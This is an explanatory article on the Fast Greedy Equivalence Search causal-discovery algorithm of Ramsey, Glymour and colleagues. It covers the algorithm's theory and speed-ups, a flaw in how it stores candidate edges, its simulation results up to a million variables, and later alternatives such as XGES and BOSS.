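# Causal search on a million variables: the Fast Greedy Equivalence Search of Ramsey, Clark Glymour and colleagues

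## What the paper tried to do, and the ideas it builds on

Fast Greedy Equivalence Search (FGES) is an algorithm that infers a graph of causes and effects from data. In *A million variables and more*, Ramsey, Glymour and colleagues (2016) ran it on simulated data with a million variables and only 1,000 observations. It recovered most of the links among the variables and reported few false ones. They also ran it on a scan of a resting human brain, treating each of about 51,000 points in the cortex as a variable.

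FGES is a faster version of an older algorithm, Greedy Equivalence Search (GES), and most of its theory comes from GES.

### The authors and their project

Joseph Ramsey, Madelyn Glymour, Ruben Sanchez-Romero and Clark Glymour wrote the paper at Carnegie Mellon University. Clark Glymour, a philosopher of science, founded the Tetrad project with his colleagues Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. Tetrad is a long-running project in the university's philosophy department that develops methods for finding causes by computer and releases them as free software. Its *Contributors* page lists Ramsey as the principal developer, and Madelyn Glymour and Sanchez-Romero among the contributors of algorithms.

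In 2014 the US National Institutes of Health gave $11 million over four years to what became the Center for Causal Discovery, a joint venture between Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh. Glymour was one of its two principal investigators and led the work on algorithms with Nicholas Nystrom of the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, whose machines later ran the million-variable search. The center's test problems were the cell signals that drive cancer, the molecular basis of lung disease, and the functional connections of the human brain. In Carnegie Mellon's *Carnegie Mellon Philosophy Department Partners With Pitt To Maximize Data Science* (2014), Glymour conceded that "the very idea of computerized aids for causal inference has been controversial" and hoped the award would make it less so.

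### Causal graphs and equivalence classes

A causal graph joins variables with arrows from cause to effect, and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Such a graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The variables with arrows into Y are the parents of Y.

An arrow from X to Y means that Y would vary if someone intervened to vary X while holding every other variable in the graph fixed, for at least some choice of those fixed values. Ramsey and colleagues stress that "fixed" means fixed by intervention, not by selecting cases where a variable happens to have a certain value. The claim holds in one direction only. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019) explain in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* that X and Y will covary if someone forces X to vary, but not if someone forces Y to vary.

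Whether an arrow belongs in the graph depends on which other variables the graph includes. In the chain X→Y→Z, X influences Z only through Y. If Y is held fixed, changing X does not affect Z, so there is no arrow from X to Z. If the graph leaves out Y, an arrow from X to Z becomes correct.

The data in question usually contain no interventions, so a search has to work from associations. Two principles connect these to the graph. Under the Markov condition, each variable is independent of everything except its own effects once the values of its parents are known. The joint probability of all the variables then breaks into a product with one factor per variable:

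P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The other principle, faithfulness, is that every independence in the data follows from the graph rather than from coincidence. With both principles, a search can work back from the independences it finds to the graphs that would produce them.

Often several graphs imply the same independences. In the chain X→Y→Z, X and Z are dependent, but once Y is known, X carries no further information about Z. The same is true of the reversed chain X←Y←Z and of X←Y→Z, where Y is a common cause, so no number of observations can separate these three graphs by their independences. In X→Y←Z, by contrast, X and Z are independent but become dependent once Y is known. For example, if Y is the sum of X and Z, and Y is 10, then learning that X is 3 tells us that Z is 7.

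Graphs that imply the same independences form an equivalence class. Two graphs are in the same class exactly when they have the same adjacencies (direct links, whatever their direction) and the same places where two unlinked variables both point into a third. GES and FGES return a class, which they draw as a graph with arrows where all members agree on the direction and plain lines where they do not. In linear systems with Gaussian noise, the main case in the paper, the data cannot determine the remaining directions. With other kinds of noise, some other algorithms can determine more of them.

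The ambiguity is smaller than the three-variable case suggests, because knowing the directions of one pair of arrows can determine the directions of others. For example, a fourth variable W might be linked only to Y in X→Y←Z. If W pointed into Y, W and X would be separate causes of Y and independent of each other. If W and X are instead associated, and the association vanishes once Y is known, the arrow must run from Y to W.

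### Why not a correlation network

Networks can also be drawn from correlations, which take less computation than a causal search. In brain imaging, the standard method is still to compute the correlation between each pair of regions, according to *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates*. Ramsey and colleagues object that correlation is symmetric, so it gives no directions, and that it links the two ends of every causal chain. The number of these extra links grows quickly with the length of the chain. A chain of ten variables has nine direct links, while a correlation network drawn from enough data would have 45, one for every pair.

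More careful methods for building undirected networks avoid this. The graphical lasso, which is widely used on large datasets, looks for pairs of variables that remain correlated after adjusting for all the others, and sets the weakest of these partial correlations to zero. In the chain X→Y→Z, adjusting for Y removes the false link between X and Z. But the method also adjusts for common effects, and in X→Y←Z, adjusting for Y creates an association between X and Z where there was none. *A Theoretical Investigation of the Relationship between Structural Equation Modeling* shows that the partial correlation between two brain regions is structurally zero only if neither affects the other and they do not both affect a third. The false link remains however much data is collected. A variable with five unconnected causes produces ten such links, one for each pair of causes.

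This objection has limits. The ideal undirected network contains every adjacency of the causal graph, as Nandy, Hauser and Maathuis (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Consistency in Score-Based and Hybrid Structure Learning*, so its errors are extra edges and missing directions. It also needs weaker assumptions than a causal graph does. *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates* defends partial correlation on roughly these grounds, acknowledging that it is an imperfect guide to causes but arguing that methods that infer direction often need complex models and strong assumptions. GES does need strong assumptions. The case for a causal graph therefore depends on whether those assumptions hold in the system being studied, and on whether a search can finish when there are thousands of variables.

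### Greedy Equivalence Search

GES looks for the equivalence class with the best score. The score measures how well a graph fits the data, minus a penalty for each parameter. Trying every graph is out of the question, since their number grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. GES makes one change at a time instead:

1. It starts with no edges, which amounts to assuming that all the variables are independent.
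2. In the forward phase it scores every single edge that it could add to the current class, adds the best one, and works out the new class, which may change the directions of other edges. It repeats this until no single addition raises the score.
3. In the backward phase it removes edges in the same way, one at a time, until no single removal raises the score.

This search is "greedy" because it takes the best step available and never looks further ahead. Greedy searches usually risk stopping at a graph that no single change can improve, even though a much better graph is several changes away. With unlimited data and under the right assumptions, GES avoids this problem.

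In large samples, adding an arrow from X to Y raises the score if X and Y are still dependent given Y's existing parents, and lowers it if they are not. So the forward phase cannot stop until every independence the graph implies is true of the data, but the resulting graph may have extra edges. *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) notes that a graph with every possible edge would also pass this test, because it implies no independences. The backward phase then has to remove the extra edges without getting stuck.

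Christopher Meek conjectured in 1997 that if graph H can represent every distribution that graph G can, then G can be turned into H by adding edges one by one and reversing others in ways that leave the equivalence class unchanged. H can also represent every distribution that each graph along the way can. Chickering (2002) proved this conjecture in *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search*. If G is the true graph and H has superfluous edges, running the sequence backwards from H shows that there is always a single edge whose removal raises the score, because the resulting graph can still represent the true distribution and has fewer parameters. The backward phase can therefore stop only at the true equivalence class.

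The superfluous edges can help GES reach the right graph. Nandy and colleagues built a four-variable system in which GES, given unlimited data, finds the right graph. When they allowed it to add only edges that the true graph contains, it ended with the wrong graph.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee applies when some causal graph over the measured variables matches the independences in the data exactly. Besides faithfulness, this requires that the system have no feedback, which a graph without loops cannot represent. It also requires that there be no hidden common causes, so any cause shared by two measured variables must itself be measured.

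An example from a lecture by Clark Glymour, in *Causal Discovery by Computer*, illustrates what the second condition excludes. The statistician R. A. Fisher had argued that the association between smoking and lung cancer could never show whether smoking causes cancer, early cancer causes smoking, or genes cause both. Glymour replied by adding two variables. In his invented data, parents' smoking is associated with a person's smoking but not with cancer, and a person's job is associated with cancer but not with smoking. If smoking caused cancer, parents' smoking would be associated with cancer. If cancer caused smoking, the job would be associated with smoking. That leaves only an unmeasured cause of both smoking and cancer. Associations can thus sometimes distinguish between Fisher's three explanations.

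GES cannot give that answer, because it has no way to represent a hidden cause. Chickering and Meek (2013), in *Finding Optimal Bayesian Networks*, tested it on simulated data from a system like this one, with four measured variables and one hidden. They proved a weaker guarantee for such cases. With unlimited data, GES ends at a graph that can represent the data exactly, and no simpler graph contained within it can do so. Here two different classes of graph meet that standard. In each, two of the four edges join variables that have no influence on one another. Ramsey and colleagues also say that GES, on which their method is based, will systematically introduce extra edges where there are unmeasured common causes.

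Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem describes only the limit in which the number of observations grows forever while the number of variables stays fixed. That is nearly the opposite of having a million variables and 1,000 observations. Nandy and colleagues proved that GES still converges on the right class when the number of variables grows as a fixed power of the number of observations, provided that the graph stays sparse and some further conditions hold. Their result is closer to what FGES is meant to do, but it also holds only in the limit.

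With a finite sample, GES is not guaranteed to return the graph with the highest posterior probability (the most probable graph given the data). Finding that graph is an NP-hard problem, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Glymour and colleagues acknowledge that searches of this family generally provide neither error probabilities for finite samples nor confidence intervals for the graph. Researchers therefore have to use simulations to find out how often the links are right at a given sample size.

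### The size of problem the authors had in mind

GES had a reputation for being slow. In *Network modelling methods for FMRI*, Smith, Miller and colleagues (2011), including Ramsey, compared ways of inferring networks from brain scans. They gave up on GES for problems of around 50 variables and 200 observations because their simulations needed many runs and each took too long. Ramsey's own group had handled larger problems, but Ramsey (2015) wrote in *Scaling up Greedy Causal Search for Continuous Variables* that the group's earlier work had reached at most 5,000 variables, with days of computation.

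Researchers mostly applied the PC algorithm, an older method by Spirtes and Glymour, to large datasets. PC begins with every pair of variables linked and deletes links by testing for independence. In preliminary simulations with many variables, Nandy and colleagues found that GES gave better estimates than PC. They suspected that researchers used PC more because it was fast on large sparse graphs and had proofs for that setting, while GES at the time lacked both the speed and the proofs.

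When a graph is dense, the number of possible next steps can grow exponentially with the number of variables, although Chickering and Meek found that on real datasets the search involved only simple graphs. Sparse graphs do not have this problem, and much of the running time came from how programmers had implemented the search. Ramsey and colleagues therefore aimed to let a scientist analyze tens of thousands of variables on a laptop within a work session, and a million or more on a supercomputer overnight.

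## How the search was made fast

An ordinary GES program spends most of its time repeating calculations. When Ramsey profiled one, he found that it rescored every pair of variables each time it added an edge, although most of the scores had not changed. The form of the score allows FGES to avoid much of this work.

### The score

For continuous data, FGES uses a version of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Each variable has its own score, which depends only on its parents:

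BIC = 2L − c k ln n

Here n is the number of observations and ln is the natural logarithm. L is the log-likelihood, which measures how well a linear function of the parents, plus Gaussian noise, fits the variable's observed values. It equals −(n/2) ln s² plus a constant, where s² is the variance the parents leave unexplained. The number of parameters, k, is the number of parents plus one. The penalty multiplier, c, is 1 in the ordinary BIC, but Ramsey and colleagues set it to 4 in all their simulations with continuous data.

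The score of a whole graph is the sum of these terms, because the Markov condition gives a product formula and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Adding an arrow from X to Y changes only Y's parents, so only Y's term changes. The program calculates the gain in score by comparing how well Y's parents predict Y with and without X among them.

In the first step, no variable has any parents. If X and Y have correlation r, making X a parent of Y multiplies Y's unexplained variance by 1 − r². The gain is therefore

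−n ln(1 − r²) − c ln n

With n = 1,000 and c = 4, the penalty term is 4 ln 1,000 = 27.6. The edge raises the score only if −1,000 ln(1 − r²) exceeds this, which requires a correlation of more than about 0.165 in absolute value. The gain is the same for X→Y and Y→X, so the program needs to score each pair only once. When Y already has parents, the same threshold applies to the partial correlation between X and Y given those parents.

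Raising c makes the graph sparser and the search faster but risks missing weak links. It does not affect the large-sample guarantee. A high penalty is hard to avoid at this scale because a million variables form about 500 billion pairs. Even if all the variables were independent, about 76,000 pairs would pass the 0.165 threshold by chance in a sample of 1,000. Under the ordinary BIC, the threshold would be 0.083 and more than four billion pairs would pass.

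Values of c are not directly comparable between the 2015 report and the 2017 paper. In Ramsey's 2015 formula, k is twice the number of parents plus one, so the penalty for each new parent is twice as large. If his program followed that formula, a multiplier of 4 gave a threshold of about 0.23.

### Reusing scores

FGES keeps a list of candidate edges that would raise the score, sorted by the size of the increase. At each step it takes the top candidate, checks that it is legal, and adds it to the graph.

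One pair of variables can have several candidates. Because GES works on equivalence classes, when it adds an arrow from X to Y it must also choose which plain lines at Y to turn into arrows into Y. It chooses among the lines that join Y to variables not linked to X. Each choice leads to a different class and can have a different gain. Some choices are illegal, because no graph in the current class allows them or because they would create a loop.

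After adding an edge between X and Y, the program has to rescore candidates that touch X or Y, since either may now have a new parent. For every other variable W, it checks the arrows W→X, X→W, W→Y and Y→W. With a million variables, that is about four million checks for each new edge, while scoring every pair again would take 500 billion.

These two changes allowed Ramsey's program to handle 1,000 variables easily and 5,000 "with great patience". The program still repeated some calculations. For example, it computed the score of Y without parents many times, because storing such scores in tables took a lot of computing resources for large problems.

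The search also saves time when updating the directions of edges. A new edge can settle directions elsewhere in the graph or make settled ones ambiguous again. The simple method, after each addition, is to erase every direction that isn't part of a pattern like X→Y←Z, where no edge joins X and Z, and then work out the remaining directions again. Building a graph with a million edges this way would mean going through the whole graph about a million times.

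FGES starts at the two ends of the new edge instead. It works out the edge directions there and moves on to a neighboring variable only if an edge to it has changed. The changes can spread far, but the program visits only the parts of the graph they reach. According to Ramsey, this gives the same result as reworking the whole graph and makes the search about five times faster.

### Parallel scoring and memory

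The first step takes the most computation, since the program must score every pair of variables before it can choose an edge. The work is easy to divide among processors because each pair can be scored independently. Before Ramsey added the local method for directions and a further shortcut for uncorrelated pairs, he could already search 35,000 variables in 1.6 hours with parallel scoring on an eight-processor laptop.

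Later steps are much harder to divide among processors. The program has to add edges one at a time, because each new edge may change which one is best to add next, and a graph with a million edges needs about a million of these steps. Processors can share the rescoring around each new edge, but there is too little of it to occupy many of them. On a supercomputer node with 40 processors, the first step used all 40 and the later steps only four to six.

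This limits the speedup less than it might seem to, because the first step takes most of the time for sparse graphs. The laptop timings in the 2015 report fit this. A search over 10,000 variables took 0.6 minutes and one over 100,000 took 50.5 minutes, which is about 84 times as long for 100 times as many pairs of variables. In a denser graph the serial part is larger, so extra processors help less.

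Memory was another obstacle. The score depends on the data only through variances and covariances, but there wasn't enough memory to compute them all once and store them. For a million variables, half of the symmetric covariance matrix would take about 2 terabytes, even at only 4 bytes per number, and the node had 384 gigabytes.

The data themselves are much smaller, about 8 gigabytes for a million variables with 1,000 observations each, at 8 bytes per number. Ramsey therefore kept the data in memory and computed each covariance when it was needed. Each computation takes about 1,000 multiplications, and that number grows with the number of observations, so the method suits datasets with many variables and few observations. Later versions may store more, since Tetrad's manual page for the algorithm, *FGES*, lists "cached covariance blocks" among the optimizations behind the million-variable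 run.

### Ignoring uncorrelated pairs

The changes so far are meant to save time without changing the result. FGES can also assume that two uncorrelated variables have no direct link between them. This assumption, called one-edge faithfulness, is not needed by GES. It lets the program discard every uncorrelated pair after the first step. When the program adds an edge between X and Y, it rescores only the variables correlated with X or Y, instead of all one million.

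The assumption fails when the effects of one variable on another cancel out. Suppose that A affects D both directly and through B and C:

B = 0.8A + noise
C = 0.5B + noise
D = C − 0.4A + noise

Through B and C, raising A by 1 raises D by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The direct effect lowers D by 0.4, so the total effect is zero and A and D are uncorrelated. With enough data, GES still finds the direct link, because once C is a parent of D, A helps to predict the part of D that C leaves unexplained. Under one-edge faithfulness, FGES has already ruled out the pair and never adds the edge.

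The error can also cause others. B and D remain associated after adjusting for C, because B carries information about A. If the search cannot link A to D, it can raise the score by adding a false link between B and D.

If the strengths of the effects were drawn at random from a continuous range, exact cancellation would have probability zero. But Ramsey and colleagues acknowledge that in finite samples, the assumption that effects do not cancel can fail for a much larger set of values. The search treats two variables as correlated only if an edge between them would raise the score. With 1,000 observations and a penalty of c = 4, this means that it treats sample correlations weaker than 0.165 as zero. It will therefore miss a strong direct effect if other paths offset enough of it to bring the correlation below that threshold. Raising the penalty to avoid false edges also widens the range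 of correlations treated as zero.

In return, the search can run much faster, although the size of the gain varied. In 2015 Ramsey reported that the assumption made the search five times faster on a laptop. The 2017 paper compares searches with and without it on a supercomputer, for 30,000 variables:

| Edges in the true graph | Time with the assumption | Time without it | Share of links found with it | Share found without it |
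|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 53.5 seconds | 54.8 seconds | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 60,000 | 3.4 minutes | 8.9 minutes | 86.7% | 87.7% |

The figures with the assumption are averages over ten simulated datasets, and those without it each come from a single dataset. In the sparser case, which has the same ratio of edges to variables as the million-variable test, the assumption saved almost no time. In the denser case it cut the time by more than half but may have made the search miss a few links. The simulations drew effects at random and kept them well away from zero, so they are little guide to systems in which opposing effects are common, such as a body that regulates its own temperature, where the mechanism's purpose may be to make effects cancel.

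Ramsey and colleagues used the assumption in their main simulations, but it is optional. They see no compelling reason to make it for small problems, where speed matters less and, in their experience, the assumption lowers the share of links found.

### Whether FGES is the same algorithm as GES

According to Tetrad, "FGES **is GES**", with engineering that makes it practical for very large problems. An R function documented in *GES Algorithm for Causal Discovery* follows this usage. It runs GES through either Tetrad, where the algorithm is called "fges", or another package, pcalg, so a researcher who asks for GES may get either program.

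With one-edge faithfulness switched on, the two algorithms differ, as the cancelling example shows. Achille Nazaret and David Blei of Columbia University report another difference in *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search*. For each pair of variables, FGES computes the gain of every possible insertion but saves only the one with the highest gain. If that insertion is illegal, FGES has no other insertion saved for the pair, even when another one is legal and would be the best move available.

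For example, suppose FGES is scoring an arrow from X to Y, and plain lines join Y to P and Q. No other pair of these four variables is linked. FGES can turn neither line, either one, or both into arrows into Y. Turning both is illegal because P and Q are not linked, and the variables whose lines are turned must all be linked to one another. If turning both has the highest gain, FGES saves that option and discards the other three. When the saved option reaches the top of the list, FGES rejects it, and X and Y stay unlinked unless a later change nearby causes FGES to score the pair again.

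The guarantee for GES requires the forward phase to continue until no legal insertion can raise the score. FGES overlooks some legal insertions, so its forward phase may stop too early, and the backward phase cannot add the missing edges because it only removes edges. In Nazaret and Blei's benchmark, FGES was slightly less accurate than GES. They suggest that the missed insertions may be the reason, but they did not test a corrected version of FGES.

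It is unclear whether the flaw follows from the original design. The list Ramsey described in 2015 has a separate entry for each option, but he also wrote that when the program removes one entry, it must remove the others for the same edge. If it does this even when the entry turns out to be illegal, it loses the legal options too.

Ramsey and colleagues checked their program by giving it the exact independences implied by a known graph instead of data. Adding an edge scored +1 if the two variables were still dependent and −1 otherwise. The program recovered the right equivalence class for every one of more than 100,000 random graphs of ten variables, which is good evidence that the basic steps worked. But with real data an illegal insertion can outscore a legal one, and that could never happen in this test because every useful edge had the same gain.

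It is unclear whether Tetrad's developers have since fixed the problem. Tetrad's *Change Log* (2026) covers the November 2026 release of version 8.0.0 and mentions no change to how FGES chooses insertions, but it records changes to the manual, so a correction to the program might not appear there. The manual page for FGES does not mention the flaw.

The search can be fast without this shortcut. Nazaret and Blei wrote a program that also reuses scores after each step, an idea they credit to the 2017 paper, but keeps every legal insertion on its list. The program also leaves outdated candidates on the list and checks whether a candidate is legal only when about to use it.

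### Searching around a single variable

Scientists often want to know only the Markov blanket of one variable, such as a disease. The blanket consists of the variable's parents, its children, and its children's other parents. Once these are known, no other variable helps to predict the variable. The children's other parents are included because two causes, such as X and Z in X→Y←Z, become associated once their common effect is known.

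Ramsey and colleagues give a version of FGES that finds the blanket without searching the whole graph:

1. It scores the target against every other variable and keeps those that are correlated with it.
2. It scores each of these against every other variable and keeps the correlated pairs.
3. It runs FGES using only the pairs it has kept.
4. It trims the resulting graph to the target's Markov blanket.

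If 20 variables in a dataset of a million are correlated with the target, the first two steps take about 21 million comparisons instead of 500 billion.

The search has to look beyond the blanket because distant variables may be needed to work out the direction of nearby links. Suppose that X and Y both cause W, W causes R, and R causes the target T. The blanket of T contains only R, and data on R and T alone can't show which causes the other. But because X and Y are independent causes of W, the search can work out the direction of the arrows into W, and from those the directions of W→R and R→T. X and Y are correlated with T, so the search includes them, works out the directions, and then drops everything except R→T.

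Ramsey and colleagues argue that this procedure gives the same answer as running FGES on all the variables and trimming the result. Their argument assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that one-edge faithfulness holds, so the faithfulness assumption is not optional here. According to Tetrad's documentation, noise in a finite sample can also add false neighbors of the target or hide real ones.

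On simulated data with a million variables, the local search took 42.9 seconds, compared with 11 hours for the full search. The local search found two links, both real and correctly directed, and missed one. This was a single run, so it shows that the method is fast at that size but provides almost no evidence about its accuracy.

The smaller tests are more informative. With 1,000 continuous variables and 1,000 edges, the search found an average of 3.1 correct links per target over 100 runs and missed 0.2, with almost no false ones. With 2,000 edges, it found 7.5, missed 2.4 and added 0.5 false links. It did worse with 1,000 three-category variables and 2,000 edges, finding 3.0 correct links on average and missing 6.3.

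The local search is useful for one or a few target variables. At 43 seconds each, finding the Markov blankets of all million variables one after another would take about 16 months.

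## What the simulations measured

A simulation starts from a known graph, so it can show how many of the links reported by FGES are real and how many real links it misses.

### The design

For each test, Ramsey and colleagues listed the variables in order and added arrows at random, always from an earlier variable to a later one, which rules out loops. Each graph had one or two arrows per variable, for an average degree of 2 or 4. In the continuous tests, each variable was a linear function of its parents plus Gaussian noise. The effects were drawn uniformly from sizes between 0.5 and 1.5 and could be positive or negative. FGES then ran on 1,000 observations with a penalty multiplier of 4, assuming one-edge faithfulness.

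These effects are strong. If X is the only cause of Y and the noise has the same variance for both, an effect of 0.5 gives a correlation of at least 0.45, well above the threshold of 0.165. The data also met the other main assumptions of GES. The results therefore describe FGES under favorable conditions.

Ramsey and colleagues compared the output with the true equivalence class, scoring links and arrowheads separately. An arrowhead is correct only if the true class has an arrow in the same direction, so an arrow where the true class has a plain line is an error. Arrowhead recall covers only the directions that the independences determine, so a recall of 90% does not mean that the search found the direction of 90% of all links.

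### Results for continuous data

| Variables | Edges | Runs | Link precision | Link recall | Arrowhead precision | Arrowhead recall | Processors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 98.9% | 94.8% | 98.9% | 90.1% | 2 | 1.2 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 98.4% | 88.0% | 96.3% | 85.7% | 4 | 8.5 seconds |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 10 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 99.0% | 90.0% | 120 | 53.5 seconds |
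| 30,000 | 60,000 | 10 | 99.8% | 86.7% | 99.2% | 84.5% | 120 | 3.4 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 83.1% | 90.6% | 120 | 11.0 hours |

In the largest test, FGES found about 948,000 of the million links and added about 62,000 false ones. This was a single run, but a second run with the same settings would probably give almost the same percentages, because the graph had so many links, most of them far apart.

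FGES met Ramsey and colleagues' goals for running time. The million-variable search finished overnight. On a two-core laptop, with one edge per variable, FGES took 3.6 seconds for 1,000 variables and 5.6 minutes for 30,000, and it was as accurate as on the supercomputer.

With one edge per variable, link recall stayed near 95% from 1,000 variables to a million. Weak effects can't be the main reason for the missing 5%, because the simulation excluded them. In similar tests in 2015, Ramsey allowed effects as small as 0.05, and his older program still found about 97% of the links. The cause may therefore lie in how the 2017 program searched, possibly in the legal insertions that FGES overlooks.

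Doubling the number of edges hardly changed link precision but lowered recall to 87–88%. In the graph with 30,000 variables and 60,000 edges, FGES missed about 8,000 links. The one-edge faithfulness assumption explains few of the missed links, since removing it raised link and arrowhead recall by only about one percentage point each.

### Why precision fell at a million variables

Ramsey and colleagues mention the fall in precision but don't explain it. A calculation that is not in their paper accounts for most of it. With 1,000 observations and a multiplier of 4, two independent variables have a chance of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ of passing the correlation threshold by luck. Multiplying this by the number of pairs gives the number of false links to expect. The published precision and recall imply how many there actually were. For graphs with one edge per variable:

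| Variables | Pairs | Pairs expected to pass by luck | False links implied by the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.08 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 450 million | 68 | 65 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 76,000 | 62,000 |

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables, while the number of real links grows only linearly. At 30,000 variables, too few pairs correlate by chance to matter, but at a million, such pairs make up about 6% of the reported links. The estimate for a million variables is somewhat too high, perhaps because chance correlations come in clusters. If X happens to correlate with Y, it probably also correlates with variables linked to Y, and one false link can account for all of these correlations.

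The ten false links at 1,000 variables are not explained by chance and may come from rings, which form where two routes join the same pair of variables, ignoring the directions of the links. Nandy and colleagues proved that if a graph has no rings, the forward phase of GES adds no superfluous links, given unlimited data. A random graph with an average degree of 2 averages about 1.3 rings of three variables and two rings of four, whatever its size. If short rings cause these errors, the number of errors should stay about the same as the graph grows, so they would be noticeable only in small graphs.

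Arrowhead precision fell further than link precision, to 83.1%. A false link can also cause the search to reverse a real one. Suppose Y causes Z, and X correlates with Y by chance but not noticeably with Z. The three variables then look like X→Y←Z, and the search may conclude that Z causes Y.

A higher penalty would probably have prevented most of these errors. With a multiplier of 6, the threshold rises to a correlation of 0.20, and only about 64 of the 500 billion pairs should pass by chance. Recall would probably fall only slightly in this simulation because its effects are so strong.

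### The million-variable run of 2015

In 2015, Ramsey had already reported a search over a million variables, using an older version of the program and a multiplier of 8. The search took 17.8 hours on 40 processors. He reported a link precision of 99.0% and a recall of 93.4%.

Some figures for this run may be in the wrong columns. Arrowhead recall is listed as 97.9%, which is higher than link recall, but it was lower than link recall in every test of up to 200,000 variables. The figures for link precision and link recall are plausible as printed, since a higher penalty should raise precision and lower recall.

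Ramsey's 2015 formula doubled the penalty for each parent. His smaller tests suggest that his program did not, though this is uncertain. With a multiplier of 4 and 100,000 variables, precision was 98.9%, which implies about 1,100 false links. Practically no pairs should pass by chance under the 2015 formula, compared with about 760 under the 2017 formula. If the program's penalty was close to the 2017 formula's, a multiplier of 8 would still have excluded almost every chance association among a million variables.

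In the smaller tests, precision also fell as the number of variables grew, from 99.7% at 20,000 to 98.9% at 100,000 and 97.8% at 200,000. The calculation predicts this decline if most false links arise by chance.

### Results for categorical data

Ramsey and colleagues also tested FGES on variables with three categories. In place of the BIC they used BDeu, a Bayesian score for categorical data. FGES again reported few false links but missed many more real ones:

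| Variables | Edges | Link precision | Link recall | Arrowhead precision | Arrowhead recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 75.0% | 89.5% | 43.8% |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 99.96% | 72.2% | 92.5% | 38.0% |
| 30,000 | 60,000 | 99.97% | 45.9% | 86.4% | 23.9% |

Ramsey and colleagues attribute the low recall to small samples. Each new parent adds one parameter to a linear model, but a model of three-category variables has a separate set of probabilities for every combination of the parents' values. Three parents have 27 combinations of values, so 1,000 observations average only 37 per combination.

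Two features of the test probably lowered recall further. Ramsey and colleagues drew the probabilities at random without excluding weak effects, which they had excluded for continuous data. They also set the score's expected number of parents per variable to one, which was the true average in the sparser graphs but half the true average in the denser one.

Ramsey and colleagues did not run a test with a million categorical variables. On a laptop, the search over 30,000 variables and 60,000 edges took 40.3 minutes, which they attributed to the laptop's 16 gigabytes of memory.

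### Whether theory supports the result

A million variables is the square of 1,000 observations, and the convergence theorem of Nandy and colleagues allows the number of variables to grow that fast. For Gaussian data, they assume that:

- some causal graph matches the independences in the data exactly;
- the number of variables grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the number of observations;
- the number of links at the most connected variable grows more slowly than n;
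- the forward phase does not attach too many superfluous edges to any variable, even if some of its steps are slightly worse than the best available;
- partial correlations that are not exactly zero stay far enough from zero to detect. The lower limit may shrink as n grows, but more slowly than 1/√n.

Ramsey and colleagues describe the last condition as probably the most criticized. It is stricter than ordinary faithfulness and hard to meet in a large graph. In a chain of ten links with a correlation of 0.5 each, the correlation between the two ends is about 0.001, too small to detect with 1,000 observations. Failing to detect this correlation does no harm, since the ends have no direct link. The search may therefore work even where the condition fails, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

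The fourth condition is hard to check because it depends on the strengths of the effects as well as the graph. Nandy and colleagues proved that it holds for graphs without rings, under some further conditions. In their simulations of sparse graphs, the forward phase rarely added many more edges to a variable than it should have.

The theorem also requires a stronger penalty than FGES used. The penalty has to grow faster than the logarithm of the number of variables, because more variables produce more chance correlations. The BIC penalty grows only with ln n. If there are n² variables, the logarithm of their number is 2 ln n, which grows at the same rate as the penalty, and multiplying the penalty by 4 does not change that. The theorem makes it plausible that a search of this kind can succeed with few observations, but it does not cover the settings in the million-variable test.

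### Denser graphs and newer algorithms

The graph in the million-variable test was very sparse and had no hubs, which are variables with very many links. Ramsey and colleagues note that biological networks tend to have hubs, and that the search slows down and misses more links when a variable has many parents. Hubs cause less trouble if their arrows point outward. In 2015 Ramsey estimated that a comfortable limit for graphs with large hubs might be 300,000 or 400,000 variables instead of a million.

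In later benchmarks, GES and FGES did well on sparse graphs but worse on denser ones. In *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search*, Nazaret and Blei compared both algorithms with their own, XGES, mostly on graphs of 25 and 50 variables with 10,000 observations. With one edge per variable, as in the million-variable test, all the methods did about equally well. With two edges per variable, GES and FGES made more errors than XGES, and the gap widened with three and four.

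Nazaret and Blei traced the problem to the search, because the graphs that GES returned had lower scores than the true graph. GES had added too many edges in the forward phase and could not remove them all afterwards. With 50 variables and three edges per variable, it made more errors as the sample grew beyond 10,000, probably because the penalty becomes weaker relative to the fit. Raising the penalty multiplier helped up to about 10, but at every value GES did worse than XGES, which removes edges as soon as doing so raises the score.

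Ejaz and Bareinboim (2025), in *Less Greedy Equivalence Search*, also changed the forward phase. They proved that with unlimited data, GES reaches the right class as long as each step raises the score, even if it isn't the highest-scoring step. In 31 of 100 simulated datasets from a four-variable example, each with 1,000 observations, the highest-scoring of three possible additions was a link absent from the true graph. Their algorithm skips a pair of variables if the score suggests the two are independent given other variables. It ran up to ten times faster than GES, with as little as half the error.

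Ramsey and Sanchez-Romero, who both worked on the 2017 paper, have since worked on a different approach. In *Fast Scalable and Accurate Discovery of DAGs* (2023), they and Andrews, with other colleagues, introduced Best Order Score Search (BOSS), which searches over orderings of the variables and chooses each variable's parents from those before it. They compared BOSS with FGES and other methods on graphs of up to 1,000 variables with an average degree of up to 20. Unlike the 2017 simulations, theirs included effects close to zero. They concluded that other popular methods fell short in accuracy, speed or both on large, highly connected graphs.

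Tetrad's manual describes FGES more favorably. It says that FGES is less accurate on very small or very dense graphs, but that with thousands of variables, accuracy often improves as the average degree rises. It gives no test results for this and cites the theorem of Nandy and colleagues, which does not state that accuracy rises with degree.

The manual is right that results on small graphs are poor predictors of results on large ones. At an average degree of 4, a random graph has about 40 rings of three or four variables, whether it has 50 variables or 30,000. These rings include most of the variables in the small graph but very few in the large one. If the search makes its errors in rings, the errors that Nazaret and Blei found at 50 variables should be much rarer at 30,000.

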